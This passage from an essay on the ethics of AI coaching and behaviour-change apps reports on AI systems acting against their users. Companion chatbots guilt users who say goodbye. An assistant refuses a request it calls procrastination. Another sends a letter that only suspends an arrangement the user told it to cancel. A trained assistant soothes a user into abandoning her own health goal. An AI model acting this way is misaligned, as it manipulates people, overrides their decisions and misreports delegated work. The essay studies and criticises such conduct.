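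Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Mike hides nothing, but he seems to manipulate her. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do this openly have usually tried to hide it and failed. That reply doesn't work well for a chatbot that openly tells users it is sad in lock-screen notifications.

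Sax (2021), in *Optimization of what?*, drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. Sax's manipulators intentionally use other people for their own ends, and consider those people's interests only when doing so serves those ends. They target characteristics they can exploit, such as an insecurity about health. They never announce what they are doing, but it may still work on someone who notices. Sax imagines a former data scientist at the meditation app Headspace who knows all of the company's techniques. She may still buy something the app offers her on a bad evening, even though she can explain exactly why the offer came then.

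Whether a technique is manipulative, then, depends on why the operator uses it. A streak is acceptable if the operator keeps it because it makes people punctual, but manipulative if the operator aims it at anxious users because they renew their subscriptions, whether or not they become more punctual. Even the £20 forfeit could be manipulative if the operator kept the money and talked the user into deadlines it expected her to miss. An assessor can't discover the operator's reasons by looking at the screen. Sax had to infer Headspace's priorities largely from its job advertisements, and accepts that these aren't proof.

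Sax's definition of manipulation also excludes tricking people out of concern for them, which Sax counts as a strength. By that definition, a charity that frightened smokers with invented test results to protect their health wouldn't be manipulating them. But the smokers would have good reason to object, so an assessor can't clear a method just because the operator means well.

Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) tests this idea on ten tactics a man might use to change a woman's plans, including guilt, nagging and making her doubt her own judgement. If bypassing reason means influencing someone without any deliberation on their part, as people imagine hypnosis or subliminal advertising does, none of the ten counts as manipulation. If it only means escaping conscious reasoning,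 the account turns into the hidden-influence view and has the same trouble explaining why guilt trips are manipulative. Lies are also a problem for the account, because the woman who cleans the house for her mother's visit reasons perfectly well from a false belief.

Habit apps are especially difficult to judge because habits are meant to bypass deliberation. The employee's if-then plan is supposed to get her to open the report before she has time to think about it, and it would be absurd to condemn the plan for that. It is better to judge a method by whether she thought about the automatic response when she set it up and can still decide to drop it. The plan and the forfeit easily meet that standard. The streak does worse, because its warning works only if she treats 41 past days as a good reason to work tonight, and they are a poor reason when her child is ill. The chatbot's message is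 worse still, because it appeals to guilt, which can be a sound response to letting someone down, when she has let nobody down.

| Technique | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Using her for the operator's ends (Sax) | Bypassing reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then plan | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if she chose it after thinking it over |
| Reminder | Manipulative if the app secretly picks her weak moments | Manipulative if it exploits those moments to increase use | Acceptable if it only recalls her plan |
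| Streak with loss warning | Probably acceptable, because she can see how it affects her | Manipulative if the operator uses her fear of loss to win renewals | Doubtful |
| Emotional appeal by the chatbot | Manipulative if it plants a false belief | Manipulative if its purpose is to keep her as a customer | Manipulative in the broader sense |
| Commitment device | Acceptable | Acceptable unless the operator exploits her failures | Acceptable if she chose it calmly and can revise it |

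The accounts differ most over the streak, because they disagree about whether being able to see an influence is enough. Sax seems right that it isn't, since people can watch themselves being drawn in and still find it hard to stop.

Klenk offers another account, which covers the well-meaning charity as well as the greedy company. On this view, manipulators don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are scheming and clever.

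This test gives a harsh result for adaptive systems. The bandit in the study by Hofer and colleagues learned only from ratings, so its choices did not directly depend on whether a message gave anyone a good reason to take a walk. The test would therefore count even a plain description of the benefits of walking as manipulative. An assessor can avoid this problem by examining the list of messages the algorithm may choose from and checking that each one gives the user a reason or helps her act on a reason she already has.

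Sax's requirement of intention is also a problem, because an algorithm might learn to send guilt-inducing messages that nobody at the company planned. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues for looking at any influence that isn't accidental, whether or not somebody intended it, which is a safer rule for an assessor. In any case, an operator that finds such messages in its logs and doesn't stop them has chosen to keep sending them.

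Operators may point out that they can't avoid influencing people, since a reminder has to arrive at some hour and in some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers this well with the example of a packed underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, having to choose an hour doesn't entitle an operator to choose the one when a user is weakest.

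None of this establishes how much harm manipulation does. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical tests can show that a technology reduces autonomy. This is a fair objection to sweeping claims about what apps do to people. An assessor can still reject a deceptive message without such a test, because the operator wrongs the user by deceiving her even if it has little effect on her.

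### Acting for the user's own good

Gerald Dworkin, whose conditions for autonomy Vice criticised, also gave a widely used definition of paternalism. Under this definition, people act paternalistically if they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy without her consent because they believe it will do her good. Kühler (2021) argues in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps* that an AI health app can fit a slightly revised version of the definition.

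Although users install these apps themselves, Kühler argues that agreeing to use an app doesn't mean agreeing to everything it does to their decisions. For example, an app might detect signs of a food intolerance and leave certain foods out of the recipes it suggests without telling the user. She can't have consented to an omission she doesn't know about. In the same way, you might ask a friend for advice and still object when he hides options that he thinks are bad for you.

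Hard paternalism overrides a person's choice even when it is autonomous. Soft paternalism only checks that the choice is autonomous, or gives the person information that makes it more so. The recipe app could easily be softer by telling the user about the possible intolerance and letting her decide whether to see a doctor, avoid the food or eat it anyway. She may care more about sharing her family's meals than about a little discomfort, and Kühler stresses that health is only one part of a good life.

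Soft paternalism depends on reasons that the user can understand. Kühler worries that AI is too opaque to provide them, and that users who trust such an app blindly will become like children who do as they are told. A coach built on a language model can now produce a fluent explanation for any suggestion, but the explanation may have little to do with how the system chose it. If an algorithm picked the suggestion because similar users rated it highly, the coach should tell the user that.

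Kühler is less convincing in treating the app itself as the paternalist. The paper compares the app to a boy whose parents have told him to watch his little sister, and who then does some of the interfering himself. But the parents remain responsible for how they delegated the job, and an app, unlike the boy, can't answer for its conduct. The operator chose the app's definition of health and should be responsible for the consequences.

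Users can also lose some control of their lives even when a system conceals nothing. Kamphorst (2020), in *Autonomy-Respectful E-Coaching Systems*, points out that automated coaches suggest actions users won't have seen before, and that their persuasive techniques can change over time and between contexts. Users may become complacent and stop comparing the suggestions with their own goals, plans and values. Kamphorst argues that this erodes the standpoint from which they make decisions, so they determine less of the course of their own lives.

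Suppose the app advises the employee to skip her Thursday lunch with a friend to get a quiet hour for the report. She accepts, as she accepted the previous forty suggestions, nearly all of which were good, but she never decided that the friendship mattered less than her reports. Nobody questions every instruction from a physiotherapist either, because that would be exhausting. But the physiotherapist is treating only her knee, whereas a coach for conscientiousness can influence most of what she does in a week.

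Kamphorst's dissertation ends with design recommendations against complacency. The diagnosis suggests that a good remedy would have the user do some of the comparing. The coach could ask for her own plan before it offers one, or give her two options with different drawbacks. When a suggestion would take time from something she has said she wants to protect, the coach could show her what she wrote and ask what she would be giving up. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites evidence that prompts to examine AI advice can reduce over-reliance. Such prompts would be maddening on every reminder, so a coach should save them for suggestions that are new or go beyond the agreed goal. If a user has accepted every suggestion for two months, the coach should ask her why she took the last few, because a user who can't say has probably stopped checking.

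### Helping users find their own motivation

Even an honest method can give people the wrong sort of motivation. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, distinguishes autonomous from controlled motivation. People are autonomously motivated when they enjoy an activity or have come to see it as worthwhile for themselves. Their motivation is controlled when they act for a reward, or to escape punishment or guilt. The theory predicts that autonomously motivated people will persist longer and perform better. It also holds that people need to feel free, capable and connected to others to make a motive their own.

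In *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, Alberts uses self-determination theory to criticise current apps, some of which call users lazy or show a virtual character taking offence when a user stays away. Alberts also separates enjoying an app from valuing the behaviour it promotes. In Alberts's example, a language app can give out gold stars, or it can recommend films, books and communities in which the learner will want to use the language. In a review of 15 papers that applied the theory to behaviour-change technology, 11 relied on making the app itself enjoyable. An assessor therefore doesn't learn much from an operator's statement that its coach is based on self-determination theory.

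The £20 forfeit is a mixed case because it works as a punishment, but the employee chose it for her own reasons. It may well get her reports in on time without making her care about them, and perhaps that is all she wanted.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that tries to draw out a person's own reasons for changing. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes the development of a chatbot that uses this method with smokers. Counsellors using the method avoid giving orders or posing as experts, and help clients connect the change to things they already value. They listen for "change talk", in which clients consider or plan a change, and "sustain talk", in which clients explain why it would be hard or say they'll carry on as before. In a successful conversation, the client uses more change talk than sustain talk.

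The method is gentle but not neutral. A counsellor who asks a smoker to say more about his cough, but lets his remarks about the pleasure of smoking pass, is steering him toward quitting. This is fair if he came for help with quitting, but not if he is making a decision that depends on his own values, such as whether to have a child, leave a marriage or donate a kidney. There, the counsellor should explore both sides with equal care and not aim for a particular answer. An AI coach may therefore draw out the employee's reasons for being punctual, because she asked for that, but it should stay neutral about whether she answers messages at night, especially when her employer is paying for the coach and would like her to.

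Chatbots can follow much of the method of motivational interviewing. In *GPTCoach* (2024), a study of a chatbot that coaches people in physical activity, experts in the method labelled what the chatbot wrote. Only 6.7% of the labels marked behaviour that conflicts with the method, such as confronting users or persuading them without permission. But when users gave reasons for changing, the chatbot tended to encourage or advise them instead of exploring those reasons further. Newer models may well do better, but an assessor should still read whole conversations, because a count of violations will mostly miss polite advice given at the wrong moment.

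Some researchers want to build the counsellor's restraint into the system. *Autonomy-supporting chatbots* (Basar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) focuses on "volitional behavior change", meaning change that people choose for themselves. Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking* describes Erkan Basar's doctoral research, in which a chatbot follows strategies that experts set in advance and asks questions to help users reflect on their own motives. Basar advises against using general-purpose AI to change health behaviour, partly because companies design it to keep people engaged. That advice may be too broad, since an operator can give a general model the same expert strategies. But Basar is right that a fluent model won't necessarily follow a counsellor's rules.

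### Skills users keep, and support that ends with the app

People abandon many behaviour-change apps within weeks, and Alberts points out that they often lose the new behaviour too, because it depended on the app. This dependence is a design fault in a system that promises lasting change.

The employee can keep using if-then plans after she deletes the app, and can write new ones when she changes jobs. The streak, the chatbot's appeals and the forfeit all end with the account, though the forfeit may have taught her how to make a similar deal with a colleague. Reminders may leave her with a lasting habit, but not if she opens the report only when her phone buzzes, because then the buzz has become her cue. A better reminder would link the report to her desk or her morning coffee and then become less frequent.

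Alberts recommends teaching people to monitor themselves and rearrange their surroundings, then reducing support as their skills grow. On this view, a drop in use of the system can be a sign of success.

Permanent support is acceptable if the user agreed to it. Luke, a heart patient in one of Sunstein's examples, may need his doctor's text messages for life, just as other people need glasses. But it is wrong to sell someone a system as a source of lasting change if the change will end when the subscription does.

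### Putting a method to the test

An assessor can start with disclosure. Before first using a technique, the operator should be able to explain it to the user in a plain sentence, such as "We count your days in a row because people don't like losing them." If the technique would stop working once she read that sentence, it depended on her ignorance. An adaptive system can't announce every message in advance, but the operator can list the techniques it may use, say what information it uses to choose among them, and let her look up why she received a particular message. Disclosure isn't enough on its own, since Sax's data scientist was fully informed and still bought the offer.

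The user also has to keep consenting as the methods change. Consent given at sign-up in January doesn't cover a new technique in April, or a new use of something she said in February. Systems that remember their users can fail here by giving more weight to what they have learned about someone than to what she now asks for. Yang collected public reports of this. In one, a user asked an assistant for one last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused.

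In Yang's experiment with 360 participants, some told an AI assistant to cancel an arrangement and received a letter that would only suspend it. Of these, 75% sent the letter, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly with other participants, fewer completed the task, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction. An AI coach that disagrees with a user should therefore say so in the conversation, where she can answer, and never act on the disagreement in work she has delegated to it.

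Refusing should be easy, and the assessor can check this by trying it. One test is to turn off the streak and see whether the rest of the coaching still works. Another is to tell the chatbot to stop mentioning a subject and see whether it comes up again the following week. A third is to try to leave and read what the chatbot writes. Yang cites research showing that emotional appeals when users say goodbye can prolong their use of AI companions. A coaching chatbot may ask once whether a departing user wants a summary, but it fails the test if it tells her that it will miss her.

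Commitment devices need an exception, because they are useless if the user can cancel them the moment she is tempted. Under Yang's distinction, a user may authorise an assistant to keep a rule in place against her own later instructions, as the employee did with the £20 forfeit. She should set the stake and the end date herself, while she is calm, and be able to cancel future forfeits after a day's delay, or immediately in case of illness or emergency. An operator that sets the stake for her or renews the arrangement automatically is imposing its own penalty on her.

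Before coaching begins, the operator should agree with the user on what would count as finished, when support will start to decrease and what she will keep afterwards, including her plans and records. After three months, the employee might get a reminder every other week, then none, and a single message a few months later asking how the Monday reports are going. If she has stopped writing them on Mondays, she can decide whether to resume the coaching, try a different method or accept writing them on Tuesdays.

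## Finding where the operator's goal has replaced the user's

An operator that cuts back its reminders as the employee improves is teaching her to do without something it sells, so it has a reason to cut them back slowly. Goal substitution means the operator's or payer's goal replaces the user's while the stated purpose stays the same. The app still promises to make her more conscientious, but its operator now judges it by how often she opens it or how quickly she answers her manager.

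The operator's goal can replace the user's without anyone planning it, and an assessor will rarely find written evidence of such a plan. An assessor will learn more by looking at how the operator earns its money, what the payer wants, what the software records as success, and what the user has started to count as success.

### The business model

Operators of popular for-profit health apps promise health, but Sax argues that the apps mainly optimise engagement and conversion. Engagement is use of the product, measured by opens, minutes, messages, streaks or renewals, and conversion is turning users into profitable ones. An app can earn money from a one-off fee, advertising, in-app purchases, subscriptions or its users' data, and Sax holds that each rewards the operator for having as many active users as possible. Apple tells developers that "the path to monetization is through engagement".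 Google offers them a tool that tracks 500 kinds of in-app event, which helps them test what brings people back.

The argument is weaker for one-off fees, because the operator already has the money and gains little if the buyer keeps using the app. Subscription revenue doesn't depend entirely on use either, since someone who forgets to cancel pays as much as someone who opens the app every day. An assessor should therefore find out what kind of use the revenue depends on.

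Sax's main example is Headspace. In October 2018 the company advertised for a senior data analyst to find "key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". It also wanted a vice president of growth who would look for new customers "while optimizing conversion and retention". Sax reads these advertisements as signs that Headspace put engagement first, though employees' work may differ from their job descriptions. But almost any subscription company hires people to win and keep customers, even if it cares about its product. Better evidence would show who prevailed when the growth team and the meditation teachers disagreed.

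Sax accepts that companies make a profit, but faults them for maximising every user's engagement whether or not it helps the user. More time with the calorie counter MyFitnessPal, for example, could harm someone with a history of eating disorders. Some users of such an app will become healthier, but Sax calls this a by-product. A company with detailed profiles of its users could instead use them to decide whom to leave alone, and Sax suggests that it should owe its users something like a duty of care.

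A company can also expand the user's goal until nobody can finish it. Fitbit's website told customers that fitness isn't only about the gym but is "all the time." MyFitnessPal filled most of its home screen with a blog about healthy living that covered headphones, alarm clocks and skincare, and some posts were advertisements presented as advice. Someone who came to lose five kilos now had a project with no end. The employee's app could do the same by moving from her deadlines to her inbox, her sleep and finally her "best self". Each step might be useful, but together they would mean she never had a reason to cancel.

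Sax (2021) argues in *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* that competition may not protect users, because to keep them, an app only has to convince them that it serves them. They may also know too little about how the app influences them to judge whether it does. This argument is especially strong for coaching that aims to change a trait. People can tell within a week whether a meal-delivery service is any good, but the employee can't easily tell whether she'd have become more punctual without the coaching.

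### Evidence from goodbyes and advertising

Job advertisements are indirect evidence, but anyone can test how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps, most of which offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers classified the chatbots' replies to the goodbyes by hand.

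| App | Replies to a goodbye that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

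To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those whose chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, helped explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after one of the manipulative replies. A company that counts messages would record all these extra messages as engagement, but in about three quarters of the 250 conversations, the person said again that they wanted to leave.

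These were single conversations with paid participants, so they don't establish that such tactics increase use over months. The tactics may even reduce it, because in another of the experiments they made people more inclined to quit the app. Most companion apps fall outside the definition of a behaviour-change system, since their makers don't promise to change anyone. Flourish, a wellness app, comes closest, and it never manipulated users who were leaving. It belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five, sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to show which of these facts mattered, but it shows that a friendly chatbot can let people leave. The audit also doesn't establish whether designers wrote the manipulative replies or the models learned them in training.

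An operator can also use what users confide for its own purposes. BetterHelp sells online counselling with human counsellors for $60 to $90 a week. To sign up, people answered questions about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and the company promised to use their health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that BetterHelp had revealed email addresses, internet addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. For example, it gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. According to the FTC, this helped bring in tens of thousands of paying users and millions of dollars.

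BetterHelp settled. Loeb & Loeb's *FTC to BetterHelp* (2023) dates the final order to 14 July 2023. The FTC announced that the order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds to customers and to stop sharing health data for advertising. Healthcare Dive reported that BetterHelp defended sharing data for targeted advertising as an "industry-standard practice". If that is true, an assessor has more reason to check for it in other products. The case concerned broken promises about privacy, and many of these customers may have had good counselling. Goal substitution can affect one part of a service while the rest still works for the user.

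### The payer

Human coaches have long worked for organisations, called sponsors, that pay for the coaching and have their own goals for it. In *An investigation of the three-way joint coaching alliance*, Lai and Smith (2019) explain that a coach usually has a commercial contract with the sponsor and a separate understanding with the client about what the client will learn. These two agreements may conflict. If the coach, client or sponsor is absent while the other two negotiate, the absent one may also suspect a secret agenda.

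Sometimes the suspicion is correct. Lai and Smith summarise research by Louis and Fatien Diochon on hidden agendas in coaching. Clients may use the sessions to advance their own careers without regard to the organisation. Sponsors may use a coach to deliver a message that managers would rather not deliver themselves, to ease out an unwanted employee, or to make staff behave alike. This usually leads to conflict or to a client who only appears to comply. *Ethics of multi-party contracting in coaching* (Lai and Turner, 2023) contrasts coaching that standardises employees' behaviour with coaching that helps people think critically.

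AI makes some of this easier to do and harder to notice. A human coach who is asked to steer a client out of her job can object or warn her. An employer using an AI coach may be able to put its wishes into instructions that the client never sees, and apply them to ten thousand employees at once.

Perhaps more often, a payer narrows the user's goal without replacing it. The employee wanted to become more conscientious, which to her meant finishing reports on time, keeping promises to her children and finally painting the flat. Suppose her employer's version of the app offers only "meeting deadlines", "responsiveness" and "ownership". These are all kinds of conscientiousness, and she picks the first two because they are closest to what she wants. Nobody has lied to her, but three months later she is answering messages at night and the flat still needs painting.

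Health insurers have a similar reason to narrow their customers' goals. A customer may want to be strong enough to lift his grandchildren. The insurer benefits if he makes fewer claims while it insures him, and it needs a goal it can verify cheaply, so a daily step target suits the insurer better than it suits him.

Coaches try to manage these conflicts with a three-way contract. The International Coaching Federation, a professional body, requires the coach to talk to the client and the sponsor before coaching begins and agree with them on roles, responsibilities, confidentiality and money (*Insights and Considerations for Ethics*, 2025). Lai and Smith interviewed 16 coaches, five clients and four managers or other representatives of organisations, and concluded that transparent contracting helps the parties communicate and may win the coaching more support. The study relied on people's accounts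 of past coaching, so it can't establish how often a contract stops a sponsor from taking over the goal.

#### What the contract keeps confidential

By default, a coaching contract should protect everything the client says. ICF (2020) defined confidentiality as covering any information obtained around the coaching unless someone consents to its release. But WABC (2015), a white paper from an association of business coaches, warns that sponsors often assume they'll receive progress reports. It says the coach has to agree with both the sponsor and the client on how often to report and how much.

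*Ethics as Infrastructure*, from the board that certifies health and wellness coaches in the US (NBHWC), discusses a sponsor whose human resources department asks for confidential information. It says the answer depends on whether the coaching agreement supports disclosure, and that the sponsor's interest in the information isn't enough. NBHWC's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* calls for separate agreements with the client and the sponsor, and for the coach to explain the limits of confidentiality by the first meeting.

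The protection therefore depends on the agreement's terms. If the employee accepts terms that allow monthly reports on her "development areas", her employer can read about them without breaching the agreement. A better agreement would withhold her goals, messages and ratings, but let the employer see how many people use the coach and, for large groups, whether they are reaching their goals. Averages also need care, because in a team of four, her manager could probably guess whose stress had raised the score.

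Employers can also give the coach information about the client. One coach quoted in Coaching at Work's *Can You See What I See?* wants the contract to say that the coach will share with the client anything others disclose about them. This matters even more for AI coaches that have staff surveys and colleagues' feedback before the first conversation. If the employee can't see what the coach has been told about her, she can't tell whether a suggestion came from her own goal or her manager's complaint.

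### The proxy

The user's goal can also be lost because the software can't measure it. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) describe this problem unusually frankly in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. Their trial, LowSalt4Life 2, tests whether timely alerts help people with high blood pressure eat less salt than they would with an app alone. When a participant in the alert group arrives at a grocery shop or restaurant, her phone detects this and the software decides whether to send an alert.

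For the first two months, the software sends an alert on a random 80% of arrivals. Half of the group then switches to a contextual bandit, the kind of learning algorithm that chose messages in the study by Hofer and colleagues. Its inputs include the time, the weather and whether the participant has opened the app in the past week. Its reward is 1 if she opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 otherwise.

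The researchers want the participant to choose food with less salt. No sensor detects that choice, and laboratory tests can't measure it for a single trip to the shop. The researchers also thought that frequent questions would burden participants and produce missing or unreliable answers. Opening the app was a reasonable proxy, because the participant might open it to look up low-salt dishes on the menu.

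The proxy works worst for the people whom the app has helped most. Early on, few participants are used to thinking about salt when they shop, so someone who opens the app is probably trying to choose well. By the last month, a participant who has learned which soups to avoid may no longer need the app. Gonzalez and colleagues accept that opening it will then no longer be a good proxy. Some invented numbers for one successful participant make the problem plain:

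| In every 10 visits | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| She opens the app within 30 minutes (the reward) | 6 | 1 |
| She makes a low-salt choice (the goal) | 3 | 8 |

The app has been very successful in achieving its goal, but its average reward has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 per visit. Anyone who saw only the first row would think the app had become much worse and try to repair it.

In this trial, the error may lead the bandit to send fewer alerts than the researchers would like once alerts stop getting people to open the app. Some participants could then not get a reminder that would have helped them keep the habit. Gonzalez and colleagues accept this risk because alerts are a burden and people get used to them.

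A retention target has the opposite effect. If the operator wants every user to open the app each week, a woman who opens it on one visit in ten looks like a customer it is about to lose. To meet the target, the software would send her more alerts, or more enticing ones. Suppose a plain reminder gets her to open the app on one visit in ten, and "See how your salt compares with your neighbours'" gets her to open it on five. An algorithm that learns from opens will select the second message, even if she makes eight low-salt choices in ten visits with either one.

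The main outcome in the LowSalt4Life 2 trial is sodium intake, so a rise in app opens can't count as success by itself. The researchers also plan to examine afterwards whether opening the app was a suitable reward. An operator that never measures the real outcome can't check its reward this way.

A coach built on a language model can combine several proxies. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, scored each reply from a health coach with this formula:

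reward = α × user's rating + β × tool success + γ × engagement

The rating was one to five stars. A tool succeeded if, for example, the coach's code ran and produced a properly labelled chart. The weights α, β and γ were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for users who found health information hard to use, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for users who were good at using it.

"Engagement" here meant small adjustments for things like the speed and clarity of a reply. It didn't reward longer conversations or return visits, which an assessor might fear from the word. The bigger problem is that the formula doesn't measure health. A prompt, clear reply with a correct chart of a user's poor sleep would score well every week, even if the sleep never improved.

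Ozolcer and Bae had only seven users, and they used the formula to compare strategies on past conversations, not to train the coach. Still, their results illustrate another danger of a single score, which is that a high average can hide poor results for one group. Using a tool in every reply had the highest estimated average reward, but it appeared to serve people badly if they had low health literacy and were confident in their own abilities.

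### The user's own standards

Users can take on a substitute goal themselves. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with an old friend. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners to meet their daily Fitbit targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

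Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone's values are rich, subtle or still forming, and their surroundings offer a simpler version, typically a number. The person adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes Nguyen's summary, "the simplified version takes over," from an interview about *The Score*, a new book on the subject.

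This can happen even if the operator doesn't want to exploit anyone. A Fitbit counts steps because a cheap device can count them, but it can't measure the pleasure of canoeing. Scores also have to mean the same thing for everyone, so they leave out whatever is particular to one person. Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. A popular coaching app with one score for conscientiousness could have a similar effect on its users.

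Using a number isn't always value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether her body feels better. If it doesn't, she can change the target or drop it. Nguyen considers this a controlled use of a proxy, because the person still judges the step count by her fuller idea of health.

The hardest cases for an assessor are those in which people describe their values as before but apply them differently, which Nguyen calls application capture. The employee may still say she wants to be conscientious, but she judges her week by her streak. On Sunday evening she finishes the app's task but doesn't make the call she had promised her mother, because the app gives no credit for it. If someone asked whether she had got what she wanted from the coaching, she would sincerely say yes. It would be better to ask how she knows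 that last week went well, and what she did that the app didn't count.

Nguyen's definition of value capture includes cases that people choose freely. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the number to motivate them, and Nguyen accepts that the benefit may sometimes outweigh the harm. The harm seems to depend on how much the number leaves out. A smoker who becomes obsessed with his count of smoke-free days loses little, because not smoking is what he wanted. A count of completed tasks is a much poorer measure of conscientiousness, which includes keeping promises that nobody records. Operators should therefore be more careful with scores when coaching a trait than when coaching a single habit. They could ask users each month whether the score still reflects what they care about, and let them rewrite or hide it.

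### When engagement helps, and who pays for success

Operators can fairly reply that a coach can't help people who never use it. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which longer engagement with continuing care predicted lasting recovery from addiction, and makes a similar point about exercise and weight. Engagement may not have caused the recovery, since people who are doing well may find it easier to keep attending. But someone who deletes an app on the second day is unlikely to get much from it, so an operator may reasonably try to prevent that.

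Pulick and colleagues also offer a way to think about how much a system should ask of people. In their model, a patient has a certain capacity to follow the treatment each day, and it changes like this:

tomorrow's capacity = *a* × today's capacity + *b* if the system recommends something + *c* if the patient does it + chance

The number *b* can be negative, because requests are tiring even when people ignore them. The number *c* can be positive if doing the activity builds a habit, or negative if it wears the patient out. Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is −0.3, *c* is 0.5 and today's capacity is 1. Leaving chance aside, her capacity tomorrow will be 0.8 if the system asks for nothing, 1.0 if it asks and she complies, and 0.5 if it asks and she doesn't. With these invented numbers, asking leaves her with more capacity on average than not asking only if she is more than 60% likely to comply.

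Pulick and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated patients, so its benefit to real ones is uncertain. But their model distinguishes taking part in the treatment from using the product, which a count of opens does not. The reply that engagement is necessary supports helping the employee write her report on Monday, but not getting her to read a notification about it.

Another reply is that payers could reward results instead of use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a coaching app costs £10 a month. A user who reaches her goal in three months and leaves brings in £30, while one who improves slowly and stays for a year brings in £120. Quick success therefore costs the operator £90, unless former users recommend the app to enough other people. A payer could outweigh that loss with a bonus of more than £90 for each user who has kept the change for some months after leaving. If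 only 70% of successful users answered the follow-up survey, the bonus would have to exceed about £129, because the operator would collect it only for those who answered.

Such payments could align the operator's interests with the user's, but only if the user chose the result. If an employer pays for faster replies to messages, the payment aligns the operator's interests with the employer's. The operator might also recruit people who would have changed anyway, so the payer should compare users with similar people who didn't have the coach. If the bonus depends on a questionnaire about conscientiousness, the operator may find it easiest to teach people to describe themselves more favourably. Payment by results is probably better than payment by renewals when the user sets the goal and someone independent measures the result.

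### What to ask the operator

An assessor should begin by asking what happens to the operator's revenue and metrics when a user succeeds and leaves. If the employee cancels because her reports are now on time, the company may record her as a success, or as "churn", the industry's term for lost customers. If it counts her as churn, along with users who left in disgust, staff whose job is to reduce churn will try to keep her too. A good operator knows roughly how many users left because they had finished, and how some of them were doing six months later. It can also explain how it stays in business when people leave, for instance through recommendations, a one-off fee or a contract that pays for results.

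The answers are more useful if they come with documents or a demonstration:

- Which number is the product team trying to raise this quarter, and does anyone's bonus depend on it? The assessor should ask for an example of a change that increased use but didn't help users, and find out whether the company kept it.
- What exactly does the adaptive part of the system learn from? The operator should be able to say when that measure would fall because a user had improved.
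- Who wrote the list of goals? The assessor can try to choose one that doesn't benefit the payer, such as working fewer evenings.
- What does the payer receive? A sample report will usually settle this faster than a privacy policy.
- Does the company use anything that users tell the coach to find or target customers?
- What does the chatbot say when a user says goodbye, cancels or announces that she has finished? Twenty attempts with fresh accounts would take an afternoon.
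- Can users change or hide their score and still get the coaching?

Some operators will say that their figures are commercially sensitive, but they can still disclose what they measure without disclosing the results. If an operator won't even say what it counts as success, the assessor shouldn't assume that its definition matches the user's goal.

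## Checking what an adaptive system learns to do to its users

An operator can answer all of these questions honestly and still not know what its software will do, because an adaptive system finds its own ways to raise its reward. Suppose the employee's app learns only from the stars she gives each suggestion. It can earn more stars by suggesting better tasks or by making her easier to please, and its algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. It could make her easier to please, for instance, by praising small steps so often that she gives five stars to tasks she would once have found trivial.

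Even if the star ratings measured a user's satisfaction perfectly, the system could still raise them by changing what satisfies her, so this problem is different from a poorly chosen proxy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant does that, and she ends up happy with her fast food. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, and Alice won't complain.

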